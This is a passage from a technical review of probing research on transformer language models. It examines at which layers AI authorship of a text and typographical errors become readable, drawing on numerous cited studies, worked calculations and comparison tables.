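Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, objected to the habit of locating a feature at the layer where a probe does best. In a real pipeline, they point out, we would place the part-of-speech step where the software adds the labels, regardless of how long later steps keep them. So they measured what each layer adds to the one before it. For this they adapted the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, with the previous layer as the baseline:

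Gain(l) = Acc([h(l); h(l − 1)]) − Acc(h(l − 1))

The square brackets mean that the probe receives the two activations joined together. Each layer's share of the total is its gain divided by the sum of all positive gains. The probe was a small neural network with 64 hidden units, so the results concern a somewhat broader kind of readability than a linear probe would measure.

They tested two pairs of tasks on BERT models for seven languages. The first pair separated words used as their most frequent part of speech from words used as a rarer one, such as "love" when it appears in the rarer of its two roles. In the second pair, the probe had to find a given word's parent in the grammatical tree (the word it depends on) or the parent's own parent. They expected the second task in each pair to come later.

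Accuracy peaked on average at layer 3.6 for words with their usual part of speech and at layer 6.1 for other words, as expected. But the largest gains came in the opposite order, at layer 2.1 for words with their usual part of speech and layer 1.3 for the others. For parents and grandparents, accuracy peaked at layers 6.1 and 6.7, while the largest gains came at about layer 2 for both. The expected order reappeared only in the share of the total gain that came from the first three layers, which was 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents, and not every model showed it. Kunz and Kuhlmann also stress how much the results varied between languages.

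A feature can gain most of its readability in the first two layers and still peak in the middle of the network. If we compared the start of the authorship curve with the peak of the typo curve, authorship could seem to come first only because we had used different points on the two curves.

A weaker version of the old order still seems to hold, in which small grammatical units become readable before large ones. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combined the expected layer with a probe that reconstructs grammatical trees, and applied this method to 50,000 single-clause sentences. In both sizes of BERT, the internal structure of phrases such as the subject had a lower expected layer than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This result doesn't support the idea that each kind of linguistic knowledge has its own layer, and because it is an average over sentences, it doesn't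 show the order in which the network handles any particular text.

### Beyond BERT

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on what transformers learn about syntax. Fifty-six of the probing studies reported where syntax was most readable, most often the middle layers. They typically described the encoding as stronger there but not exclusive to those layers, and they disagreed on where "middle" ends and "upper" begins. The agreement on middle layers partly reflects a focus on one model family and one language, since BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in the review and 69% of the papers tested only English. It also concerns where readability peaks, a focus that Kunz and Kuhlmann criticised.

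BERT's layer numbers probably don't apply to the models behind today's chatbots. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, measured how sharply the main directions of variation in the activations turn from one layer to the next. The sharpest turn came on average 56% of the way through the network in 13 BERT-like models built for comparing texts, and 78% of the way through in six ordinary generative models. This suggests that the two kinds of model divide processing among their layers differently, though it doesn't show where any particular feature becomes readable.

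*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) provides better evidence on individual features. Tikhomirova and Wulff trained linear probes for 58 properties of words, including how often a word occurs, the age at which people learn it, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. They probed ten models, five of them BERT-like and five generative, with 14 to 32 billion parameters. They scored each probe by how much better it predicted the real values than shuffled ones. They then summarised each curve of scores across layers by its centre of mass, which is the average depth weighted by how far each layer's score lies above the lowest.

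Frequency and other properties of word use became readable earlier, and emotional, sensory and social properties later. Rank correlations between the models' orderings were all above 0.3, and some exceeded 0.7 between models of the same type. Frequency is the property most relevant to our question, because a typo turns a common word into a rare string. If a typo probe mainly picked up rarity, we would expect it to succeed fairly early.

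The apparent location of a feature depended heavily on how Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted a word's activation, and they found that changing the extraction method could matter as much as changing the model. They fed the word to the model by itself, inside the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", or in 50 different sentences whose activations they averaged. The curves for isolated words varied more from layer to layer and peaked later than those for words in context, which were much flatter and stayed at 80 to 90% of their maximum through large parts of the network. The centre of mass of such a flat curve lies near the middle whatever the feature, so the order of the features must often depend on small differences.

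The last layer was never the best layer for any feature in any model. In the generative models, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. A feature readable only near the output would therefore be an exception, though none of the 58 features tested concerned misspelling.

### Four stages of processing

Probes for separate features produce many curves but don't explain their shapes. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose an explanation for generative models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, mainly by deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers while the model was running. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. But the damage varied greatly between layers, and this, together with other measurements, led Lad and colleagues to suggest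 that the models process text in four stages.

In the first stage, which they call detokenization, the model joins the pieces of words and names into units. Deleting the first layer ruined the output, and attention in the early layers went disproportionately to the five preceding tokens, as one would expect if the model were assembling words from neighbouring pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) has since located this step much more precisely using activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another and measures the effect. In Llama2-7B, it traced the joining of English words to layer 1, where attention carries information forward from the earlier pieces of a word and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. A probe on early-layer activations distinguished successful from failed joining with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97.

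The second stage, feature engineering, builds up features that may be useful for later predictions. Lad and colleagues rely partly on earlier work, which found that probes for features such as places and dates became steadily more accurate across these layers. Their own evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token probabilities to an earlier layer's activations, showing what the model would predict if it stopped there. In this stage the intermediate predictions hardly moved towards the final one, so the layers were not yet choosing a token.

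The third stage starts about halfway through the model. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become more common, and the intermediate predictions begin to approach the final one. Lad and colleagues think that many components contribute to the prediction of the next token, which would explain why losing one layer does so little harm. In the fourth stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it. The final layers then narrow down the prediction and remove features that are no longer needed. Swapping the last two layers did severe harm in the Pythia models but little in GPT-2, so the evidence for a special role is weaker for the last layer than for the first.

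Lad and colleagues describe their evidence as tentative. The stages overlap and have fuzzy boundaries, and some kinds of token may go through them differently. They did not probe for surface features, so any prediction about typos is an inference from their account.

Surface features should be readable in the first layers, at least at the positions of the words concerned, because the model has to assemble words from their exact tokens. Once it has a representation of the whole word, it needs the original spelling less, so surface features could become harder to read in the middle layers. Spelling, capital letters and punctuation matter again near the output, where the model has to predict one exact next token. A typo earlier in the text would become more readable there only if it affected that prediction. This suggests a curve that is high at both ends and lower in the middle, whereas the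 supposed typo curve is flat until the last few layers.

BERT's surface features show little sign of such a second rise. Sentence length becomes steadily harder to read after layer 3. Accuracy on word content recovers slightly at the end, from 42.8% at layer 11 to 49.1% at layer 12, but the probe read it at the marker before the text, where BERT does not have to predict a word.

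## Why can AI authorship be read from early layers?

Probes can probably detect AI authorship in early layers because AI and human writers choose slightly different words. The embeddings carry those differences before the first layer, and a probe can use them as soon as the position it reads contains information from enough of the text. Most of the measurements fit this explanation, although they come from very different set-ups.

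### How early the measurements put it

Masrour and colleagues found that probe accuracy in the Pangram detector rose from 0.83 after layer 2 to 1.0 at layer 24. They drew their texts from a collection that covers 26 AI models and sources as varied as scientific abstracts, product reviews and self-published books. The figures are rough because they used only 100 test texts, and authorship may have been readable before layer 2, the first layer they probed. A bigger problem is that Pangram trains this network to separate human from AI text. Such training tends to make authorship easier for a linear probe to read, much as training made image classes easier to read in the classifiers that Alain and Bengio probed, and it could account for some of the early signal.

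A second probe on the same detector predicted which of six model families, such as OpenAI, Google and Llama, had produced an AI-written text, a task Pangram does not train the detector for. Using 3,000 texts, the probe reached 91% accuracy at its best layer, compared with about 17% for guessing. Masrour and colleagues repeated this on two older versions of the detector. Accuracy rose in the early layers of all three versions. After layer 12, it began to fall in version 3.2 but stayed high in 3.1 and 3.3.2, even though 3.2 was better than 3.1 at telling human from AI text in the company's own tests. The early rise therefore seems fairly stable, while the rest of the accuracy curve can depend on training details that have little to do with how well the detector works.

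A frozen general-purpose model gives cleaner evidence, because nobody trained it to detect AI text. Quaremba and colleagues trained last-token probes at every layer of Llama-3-8B on four benchmarks, which vary the subject area, language, AI model and writing task. Performance rose sharply up to about layer 5 of 32 and then stayed roughly level. On the hardest benchmark, which consists of Wikipedia editing tasks, averaging the probe scores from all layers gave an AUC between 0.90 and 0.98, while the first layer alone gave between 0.54 and 0.63, which is not much better than chance.

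The first layer did far better in *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026), which tested whether a model's activations distinguish its own writing from human writing. The study had four models summarise up to 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences, and compared the results with human summaries of the same articles. Average summary lengths ranged from 26 to 44 tokens. The probe was a linear discriminant analysis, which also fits a flat boundary, applied to the average activation over all tokens. With only the summary as input, and not the article, the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.992. The first layer was the worst, but it was only 1.8 percentage points behind, so it must have scored about 0.97. Without the first layer, the gap between the best and worst layers was at most 1.2 points in any of the four models.

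Laubrock probed the embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. On short German chat messages, a probe on the average embedding reached a d′ of 1.48. Probes at two thirds of the network's depth did about as well on the same messages, with a median d′ of 1.35 across models.

| Study | Model | Read position | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laubrock (chats) | six open models | average embedding, then last position of the prompt | d′ of 1.48 before layer 1 | median d′ of 1.35 at two thirds of the depth |
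| Ardoin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | average over the summary | AUC of about 0.97 at the first layer | AUC of 0.99 at layer 15 |
| Masrour and colleagues | Pangram 3.3.2 | unspecified | accuracy of 0.83 after layer 2 | accuracy of 1.0 at layer 24 |
| Quaremba and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | last token | AUC of 0.54 to 0.63 at the first layer (Wikipedia tasks) | roughly level from about layer 5 |

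The read position probably explains much of the disagreement about the first layer. A probe that averages over the text can read authorship almost immediately, but a probe at the last token can read it only after attention has moved information there from the rest of the text, which seems to take about five layers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of read position, because the texts differ too. Ardoin and colleagues trained each probe to recognise summaries from a single AI model, while each probe on the Wikipedia tasks had to recognise text from six, which is probably harder.

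Averaging activations across tokens is not better at every layer. When Quaremba and colleagues combined the scores from all layers, averaged activations gave an AUC 0.02 to 0.16 lower than last-token activations. Averaging seems to help most in the first layers, before attention has combined information across tokens.

### How small differences add up

The average embedding of a text depends only on which tokens it contains and how often. If f(v) is the share of the text's tokens that are the vocabulary item v, and e(v) is the embedding of v, then the average is

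ē = Σ f(v) · e(v)

A linear probe on this average computes

w · ē + b = Σ f(v) · (w · e(v)) + b

The probe gives every item in the vocabulary a fixed score, w · e(v), and averages these scores over the text. It is therefore a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often words occur and ignores their order. Masrour and colleagues made the same connection, and found their result after layer 2 intuitive because bag-of-words models often detect AI text adequately.

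The probe is more constrained than an ordinary bag-of-words classifier because tokens with similar embeddings must get similar scores. This can help when there are few training texts. A probe that learns to treat "utilizing" as a sign of AI will probably treat "utilization" the same way, even if that word wasn't in the training texts.

Very weak differences can be enough. Suppose that the score of a token is on average 0.1 standard deviations higher in AI text than in human text. A single token would then be nearly useless, because the best threshold would classify only 52% of tokens correctly. Averaging over n independent tokens leaves the difference between the two means unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n. The distance between the classes becomes

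d′ = 0.1 × √n

With 400 tokens, d′ = 0.1 × √400 = 2. If the averages are normally distributed and the classes are the same size, a threshold halfway between the two means classifies a text correctly with probability Φ(d′/2) = Φ(1), or about 84%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This example's result is close to Pangram's 0.83 only by coincidence.

Real tokens are not independent. A text about football repeats football words, a formal opening makes formal words more likely later on, and the first piece of a long word almost determines the next piece. If the scores of any two tokens in a text have a correlation of ρ, the distance shrinks to

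d′ = 0.1 × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

With a correlation of even 0.01, the 400 tokens are worth only about 80 independent ones, so d′ falls to 0.9 and accuracy to 67%. A longer text would hardly help, because d′ cannot exceed 0.1/√0.01 = 1 at any length.

A probe can get past this limit by combining different habits. If the habits vary independently, the squares of their d′ values add up, so four habits with a d′ of 1 each give a combined d′ of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. An early authorship signal therefore probably depends on many habits as well as many tokens.

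However, the square-root rule fits actual data poorly. Quaremba and colleagues trained probes on scientific texts cut to different lengths. The AUC was 0.85 with 25 characters, 0.91 with 100 and 0.99 with 200, which correspond to a d′ of about 1.5, 1.9 and 3.5. The rule predicts that d′ should double when the text becomes four times as long, but it rose by only about a quarter between 25 and 100 characters. It then almost doubled between 100 and 200 characters, when the rule predicts a rise of only 41%. An AUC of 0.85 is also surprisingly high for 25 characters, which is only four or five words, so a few words in this collection must reveal a lot about authorship.

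Laubrock's chat messages support the same conclusion. Each message had 25 words, so if the words were independent, a d′ of 1.48 would require an average difference of about 0.3 standard deviations per word, three times the difference in the example above. Weak cues can be enough in a long text, but many of the cues in these collections are apparently not that weak.

Strong and widespread cues would also explain why the probes need so little training. Quaremba and colleagues' probes came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 of the 1,500 available labelled texts. Reducing each activation to its ten main directions of variation, instead of 100, lowered AUC by only 0.05 to 0.12 on the Wikipedia tasks. Much of the difference between AI and human writing therefore lies along the directions in which texts vary most, where a probe can easily detect it.

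### Which habits these are

The words associated with AI text are about what a regular reader of it would expect. In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) used pooled activations to compute a direction separating human from AI text at each layer of four small frozen language models. They then used the logit lens to find which tokens each direction promotes. "Utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors" appeared on the AI side in all four models. The human side had more casual words, such as "anyway", "basically" and "really". Single-layer readings were noisy, so they combined readings from the last third of the layers. The word lists therefore describe late directions better than early ones.

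Their detector also provides some indirect evidence about depth. It gives each text one score per layer, measuring how closely the text's activation aligns with that layer's direction, and fits a logistic regression to the scores. On the DetectRL benchmark, the regression put the most weight on layers 0 to 2, 14 to 18, and 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva associate the early peak with surface cues in the vocabulary. On a second benchmark, MIRAGE, the weight was concentrated in layers 29 to 31, at the end of the network.

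A layer with little weight might separate the texts just as well as one with a lot. Scores from neighbouring layers are likely to be similar, so the regression can move weight from one layer to another with almost no effect on its predictions. The weights therefore don't show how accuracy changes with depth. The difference between the benchmarks may still be meaningful. MIRAGE includes human texts that an AI only polished or rewrote. Many of the original words presumably survive in them, which could leave fewer signs of AI authorship in the early layers, though Vishnyakov and Gaintseva did not test this.

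Results on disguised text also fit the vocabulary account. Masrour and colleagues collected about 1,900 texts from "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. From the first probed layer onward, the probe rated these texts as more human than the AI originals. Rewriting changes word choice, so this is expected if the early probe relies on vocabulary. A separate probe for distinguishing human, AI and humanized text reached 98%, so rewriting evidently leaves detectable patterns of its own.

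The probe might instead detect how predictable a text is, since language models tend to write text to which language models assign high probability. Ardoin and colleagues tested this by scoring each summary with the model's perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. With the article available, perplexity worked almost as well as the probe. Without it, perplexity's AUC was between 0.32 and 0.52, while the probes stayed above 0.98, so the probes can't have relied on predictability in this simple form. Simple formatting doesn't explain the result either. After they put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. None of these controls removes differences in vocabulary.

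Some of the habits involve more than single words. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, split the activations of Gemma-2-2B into thousands of more specific features and looked for those that distinguish AI text. The most useful ones responded to long-winded introductions, repetition, needless complexity, formality and overly assertive claims. Their classifier used decision trees, so the results don't measure how well a linear probe would do. It generalised well to new kinds of text from layer 8 to layer 20, and best at layer 16. Detecting features such as repetition requires comparing one part of a text with another, which the embeddings alone cannot do. This suggests that the early layers give a probe information about vocabulary and that later layers add information about patterns across sentences.

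### Does AI text occupy a narrower region?

Quaremba and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why a linear probe works. They compared the spread of the activations of human and AI texts at each layer, using four measures. One of them, anisotropy, is the share of the total variation that lies along the single most important direction:

Anisotropy = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the activations after subtracting their mean, with the largest first. AI text had higher anisotropy across most middle and later layers. It also had lower entropy and effective rank, which means that its variation is spread over fewer directions, and a lower intrinsic dimension, which means that fewer numbers are enough to describe its local structure. In short, AI texts resemble one another more than human texts do.

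This is a reasonable description of the difference, but it doesn't explain why a linear probe can detect it. If human texts were scattered widely around a point and AI texts were packed tightly around the same point, a curved boundary around the centre would separate many of the texts. A flat boundary through the centre would put half of each group on each side, so a linear probe would have an AUC of 0.5. Linear separation requires the groups to have different centres, or at least different positions along some direction, and a difference in spread doesn't guarantee this.

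The geometric account also fits poorly with the timing. The gap in anisotropy is clearest in the middle and later layers, while the probes level off by about layer 5. This objection doesn't apply to entropy, because its gap extends across the layers. The geometric differences were also sometimes smaller in collections with several AI models or with deliberate attempts to evade detection. DetectRL has both, yet the probes had an AUC of almost exactly 1 on it.

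Both findings could have the same cause. If AI models keep using the same formal vocabulary, their texts will vary less, which would narrow the region their activations occupy, and the average of those activations will also shift towards that vocabulary. Quaremba and colleagues present the geometry only as a plausible explanation. They have better evidence that the boundary is flat. When they replaced the linear probe at a middle layer with increasingly complex neural networks, performance got worse.

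### Is there a single AI direction?

If AI authorship were one property, probes trained on different collections of text should learn weights that point in roughly the same direction. Quaremba and colleagues compared the weights of probes trained at layer 16 on 16 sets of texts. The weights were very similar within each of the four benchmarks and moderately similar between benchmarks. Probes trained on one part of a benchmark also worked on other parts, with an average AUC between 0.81 and 0.99, depending on the target. The signal even carried over from Russian to Chinese social media posts.

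Laubrock found almost the opposite with three German collections. The first has 61 chat messages by students and 239 by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same topics. The second has 103 segments of newspaper articles, 38 by a local journalist and the rest by GPT-5.4. The third has 119 textbook summaries and 119 ChatGPT summaries of the same chapters. Within each collection the probes worked well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the news and 3.70 for the summaries. The last value is close to the maximum possible with that many texts.

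But the probe trained on news put the classes in the wrong order when Laubrock applied it to the chats. In the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, it rated the student's message as more AI-like than the AI's in roughly two out of three comparisons (d′ between −0.46 and −0.60, or an AUC of about 0.34 to 0.37). Probes trained on the chats did better on the news but were still weak, with d′ between 0.37 and 0.87. Laubrock concludes that no single authorship direction holds across text types, because a property that marks AI text in one collection can mark human text in another.

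The direction from human to AI writing depends on the human writers as much as on the AI. Laubrock found that the AI chat messages used a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages, but a journalist might well use a more varied vocabulary than an AI. A probe trained on that journalist's writing would associate varied vocabulary with human authorship and misclassify the students' messages.

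The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Quaremba and colleagues tested transfer only within a benchmark, where the same research team had collected all the texts and produced the AI versions in similar ways. Between benchmarks, they report only moderate similarity of the weights, and they say they have not established a universal direction. Laubrock's AI texts were also unusual. Many of the prompts asked the model to copy a particular person's style, and some of the texts were then revised to remove features that students had identified as typical of AI. This may have removed the formal register that other collections share. The news probe was also trained on only one journalist and 14 articles, so some of what it learned was probably specific to that writer.

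Other studies also find that transfer works, but with clear limits. Using GPT-Neo, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva got an AUC of 0.82 when they trained on story writing and tested on news, compared with 0.99 when they trained on reviews and tested on stories. The best of their other models scored at least 0.94 on every such combination. The method used to compute the direction mattered even more. Directions based on logistic regression transferred well, while differences between the class averages sometimes did little better than chance on a new subject area. The difference between the averages includes everything that happens to distinguish the two groups in one collection, whereas logistic regression can give less weight to properties that vary a lot within each group, such as topic.

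A classifier's accuracy also depends on which AI model wrote the text. When Ardoin and colleagues trained a classifier on summaries by Ministral-3-8B, it was over 99% accurate on Ministral's own summaries but only 77 to 81% accurate on those by Llama models. Classifiers trained on Llama summaries were about 98 to 99% accurate on Ministral's. Kuznetsov and colleagues found some features that worked across many subject areas and others that were specialised, such as overcomplicated syntax in scientific papers and excessive detail in financial texts. The general features did worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan and T0. These results suggest a set of overlapping directions, some reflecting habits common to most modern AI models and others reflecting habits limited to one model or kind of text.

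Laubrock reports the authorship probes at one fixed depth, so the reversal doesn't show where authorship first becomes readable. When Quaremba and colleagues tested the probes on a different part of the benchmark, performance rose until about layer 10, instead of layer 5, and then dropped somewhat in the final layers. Kuznetsov and colleagues likewise found the best generalisation in the middle of their network. The cues that become readable first may therefore be those most closely tied to one collection, such as words that are common in it, while cues that hold more widely become readable in later layers. But transfer is also a harder test, which can delay the plateau even if the cues are the same.

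### Telling two novelists apart

Some kinds of authorship become readable only in later layers. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut George Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* into excerpts of up to 128 tokens and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. When the excerpts were long enough and had passed through enough layers, a linear probe on the last token could tell the two authors apart with over 90% accuracy. It did much worse with short excerpts or in early layers. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that deep layers, unlike early ones, encode authorship.

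The read position is a simpler explanation. The excerpts could end anywhere, even mid-word, so this probe too could use information from the other tokens only after attention had brought it in. A short excerpt also contains fewer words from which to recognise a style. Both would delay the rise even if Eliot and Woolf differed only in vocabulary.

Another of their experiments suggests that the probe relies mostly on vocabulary. When they shuffled the tokens of each excerpt into a random order, which destroys the syntax, and retrained the probe, it still reached 97% accuracy. When they shuffled blocks of 32 tokens and left the order within each block intact, accuracy was 92%. So the probe doesn't need word order, and an average of the embeddings, which ignores word order, might separate the two novels before the first layer. Sarfati and colleagues did not report that test.

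Differences in topic could also help the probes, since the two novels have different characters and settings. To control for this, Sarfati and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six themes. Linear probes could still tell the two models apart. In a larger test with 13 novels, a nonlinear probe was 75% accurate overall and confused books by the same author more often than books by different authors. This suggests that the probes pick up some traits of the writer, not just of the book. Those traits could still be mostly word choice, because writers reuse their favourite words across books.

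Quaremba and colleagues also used the last token and found a plateau by layer 5, so read position can't account for the whole difference between the late rise for novelists and the early rise for AI text. The two studies also differ in model, text length and how distinctive the writers are, and any of these could account for the rest. The difference therefore doesn't show that one kind of authorship is deeper than the other.

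### Is authorship a surface feature?

Detecting AI authorship in these experiments may require much less than the judgement about the whole text that the puzzle about typos assumes. The strongest evidence is Laubrock's comparison of the probes with classifiers that use no language model. A logistic regression on single words and word pairs reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, compared with the probes' median of 1.35. On the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, its AUC was at least 0.99. Laubrock describes the cues as largely ordinary regularities of vocabulary and style.

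Vishnyakov and Gaintseva argue that their directions capture more than surface features. For comparison, they built a classifier from simple counts of dashes, formatting marks, connectives such as "Moreover", and a few polished phrases. It had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, where their full detector scored 13 to 24 points higher, and 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL, where the detector scored 9 to 12 points higher. But the counts cover only a small part of the vocabulary, and the detector can draw on all of it, so the gap could come from thousands of other word choices, which are also surface features. A classifier that uses all the words, like Laubrock's, would be a fairer comparison.

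Word counts probably miss some signs of AI authorship. Repetition and long-winded introductions depend on how a text develops, and a probe in the middle of the network may well use them. But an early probe can do well without them. It most likely detects surface cues in the first few layers that correlate with AI authorship, and calling these cues "authorship" makes them sound more abstract than they are.

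This weakens the contrast with typos considerably. Both features are present in the tokens before the first layer, so the network doesn't have to solve a harder problem for one than for the other before a probe can read it. They differ more in how much of the text carries the signal. AI habits appear throughout the text, so averaging 400 tokens strengthens their signal relative to the noise. A single typo affects perhaps two or three tokens, so the same averaging dilutes its signal more than a hundredfold.

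## What happens to a typo inside a language model?

A typo changes the tokens that enter the model, so evidence of it is present before the first layer. The early layers combine the pieces of the misspelled word, and by the middle of the network the activation at the last piece often resembles the model's representation of the intended word. Information about the error can also reach later positions in the text. In some models, many of the neurons that respond most strongly to typos are near the output, but there is little evidence that typos can be detected only there.

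### What the typo does to the tokens

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "a young swan". "Young" is a single token, but a stray "e" turns it into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg".

Neither piece is wrong by itself. "You" is one of the most common words in English, and "neg" could be part of "renegade". Only the combination reveals the typo, and a probe that reads one embedding at a time can't detect combinations. A probe on the average embedding might do a little better, because typos produce more word fragments than correct text does. But names and technical terms also break into fragments, so fragments are only a weak sign of an error.

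The position of "you" never receives any information about the typo, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first position that can combine the two pieces is "neg", once attention has brought information over from "you". A probe that reads "you" instead of "neg" would stay at chance at every layer.

Other typos produce an ordinary word, such as "form" for "from", and only the context shows that something is wrong. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, tested how well BERT can identify the intended word from context. They found English words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, hid one such word in each of about 2.6 million sentences, and compared the probabilities BERT gave to the possible words. BERT preferred the original word in 96.6% of the sentences. This was an easy test, because there were usually only two candidates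 and BERT could use the correctly spelled text on both sides. At the position of the typo, a GPT-type model has only the preceding words as context.

### Joining the pieces and recovering the word

Busigin and Pinter traced the joining of English word pieces in Llama2-7B to layer 1. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied when the joined pieces become recognisable as a word, mostly in the same 32-layer model.

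Their first experiment comes close to a probe for misspellings. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four pieces, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces between words. They kept word endings at the end so that the last piece alone would not show whether the item was a real word. A classifier labelled each item as a word or nonword from the four most similar activations in the training set. At the last piece, accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy reached only 61%, so the classifier evidently needed the complete word.

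"Youneg" is also made of ordinary pieces that don't form a word, so typos might follow a similar curve. But typos resemble real words much more closely than shuffled pieces do, which probably makes them harder to detect. The classifier also wasn't linear, and a linear probe could show the rise at a later layer.

In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model recovers the intended word. They took words that are normally a single token and either split them into pieces (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts") or added a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. At each layer, they compared the activation at the word's last token with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and checked whether the original word was the closest match.

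The match rate peaked around layer 15 for both kinds of words, at more than 80% for words with artificial splits and about 40% for words with typos. Of the words with typos, 66% matched the intended word in at least one layer. The intended word had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary to count as a match, so 40% is far above chance. The model also received the 100 tokens before each word, but removing this context lowered the rates only slightly, so most of the recovery must come from the word's own pieces.

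The match rate declined after the middle layers, possibly because the activation starts to represent the next token instead of the current word. A probe for the intended word would therefore probably peak in the middle of this model, but the late typo curve has the opposite shape.

Kaplan and colleagues also studied how the model joins tokens into words, using ordinary words with several tokens. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of such a word attends more to the tokens just before it than a single-token word does, and in the following layers it attends to them less. The feed-forward networks then add the representation of the whole word. For 85% of the words tested, an update promoting the whole word appeared before the word could be read from the activation.

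Repairing a typo can depend heavily on a single attention head. In Llama-3.2-1B, a head in the first layer moves information between pieces of the same word. The model normally explains "comptuer" as a computer, but when this head's output is set to zero, it explains the word as a verb meaning "to be a part of something". Its handling of correctly spelled text hardly changes. No other head has a comparable effect on repairing isolated words whose first two letters are swapped, though others may contribute when there is more context or a different kind of typo.

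### The depth depends on the readout

The intended word seems to be recoverable by the middle layers of Llama2-7B. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports the depth at which it first appears in five newer models, but the result depends greatly on the method.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues took their typo task from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). They gave the model sentences that each ended in a common misspelling, and tried to read the correct word from the activation at the last token using each method. They recorded the first layer at which the correct word ranked among a method's top ten tokens, as a percentage of the model's depth. If the word never reached the top ten, they counted it as 100%. They then averaged the results.

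| Model | Embedding lens | iLens | Logit lens | J-lens | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.6 | 21.5 | 44.4 | 64.2 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.5 | 25.9 | 43.0 | 72.5 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.2 | 21.9 | 45.8 | 86.7 | 98.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.0 | 20.8 | 70.1 | 78.2 | 100.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 12.0 | 29.6 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 98.4 |

The embedding lens compares the activation with the input embeddings, much as Kaplan and colleagues did. iLens runs the activation through the model's remaining layers but blocks attention to all other positions, so no more information can come in from the rest of the text. The J-lens replaces the remaining layers with a linear approximation of their average effect on the model's present and future output. Patchscopes puts the activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue.

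All five methods read the same activations, so the differences between columns come entirely from the methods. In Qwen3.5-9B, the intended word appears after a tenth of the network or after nine tenths, depending on the method. The very late figures mostly reflect failures, because Patchscopes almost never found the word and each failure counts as 100%. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the J-lens, describe its output in roughly the first third of a model as noisy and largely uninterpretable.

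Excluding Patchscopes, the iLens figures vary least between models, at 21 to 30% of the depth. By then, the activation usually contains enough information for the rest of the network to produce the intended word without more input from other positions. This doesn't establish that the word is linearly readable there, because the remaining layers are a highly nonlinear readout and may do much of the recovery themselves. The early results of the embedding lens in three of the models are harder to interpret, because a common misspelling might have its own token, whose embedding could resemble that of the correct word from the start.

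### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked at individual neurons instead of whole activations. A neuron here is one of the numbers between the two linear steps of a feed-forward network. They studied ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The task was to name a word from its definition. Given "a young swan", for example, the model should answer "cygnet". From about 62,600 dictionary entries, the researchers selected for each model the 5,000 that it answered correctly with the highest probability (1,000 for the Llama models), so accuracy without typos was 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the token that mattered most for the answer.

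"Youneg" has two tokens and "young" only one, so a neuron that responds to split words could look like a typo detector. To rule this out, Tsuji and colleagues made a third version of each definition, with correct spelling but the same number of tokens as the version with the typo. "Young" became "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron by

Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split))

where s is the neuron's average activation for each version, measured at the tokens of the affected word and at the position just before the answer. If a neuron averages 0.2 on clean definitions, 0.8 on split ones and 0.9 on those with typos, its score is only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, because it responds mostly to the splitting.

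Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons". The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the last fifth of their layers, while the Gemma 2 models had many in the first fifth. All of the models also had many in the layers between. The share of typo neurons in the late layers grew, even in Gemma 2, when a definition had sixteen typos instead of one.

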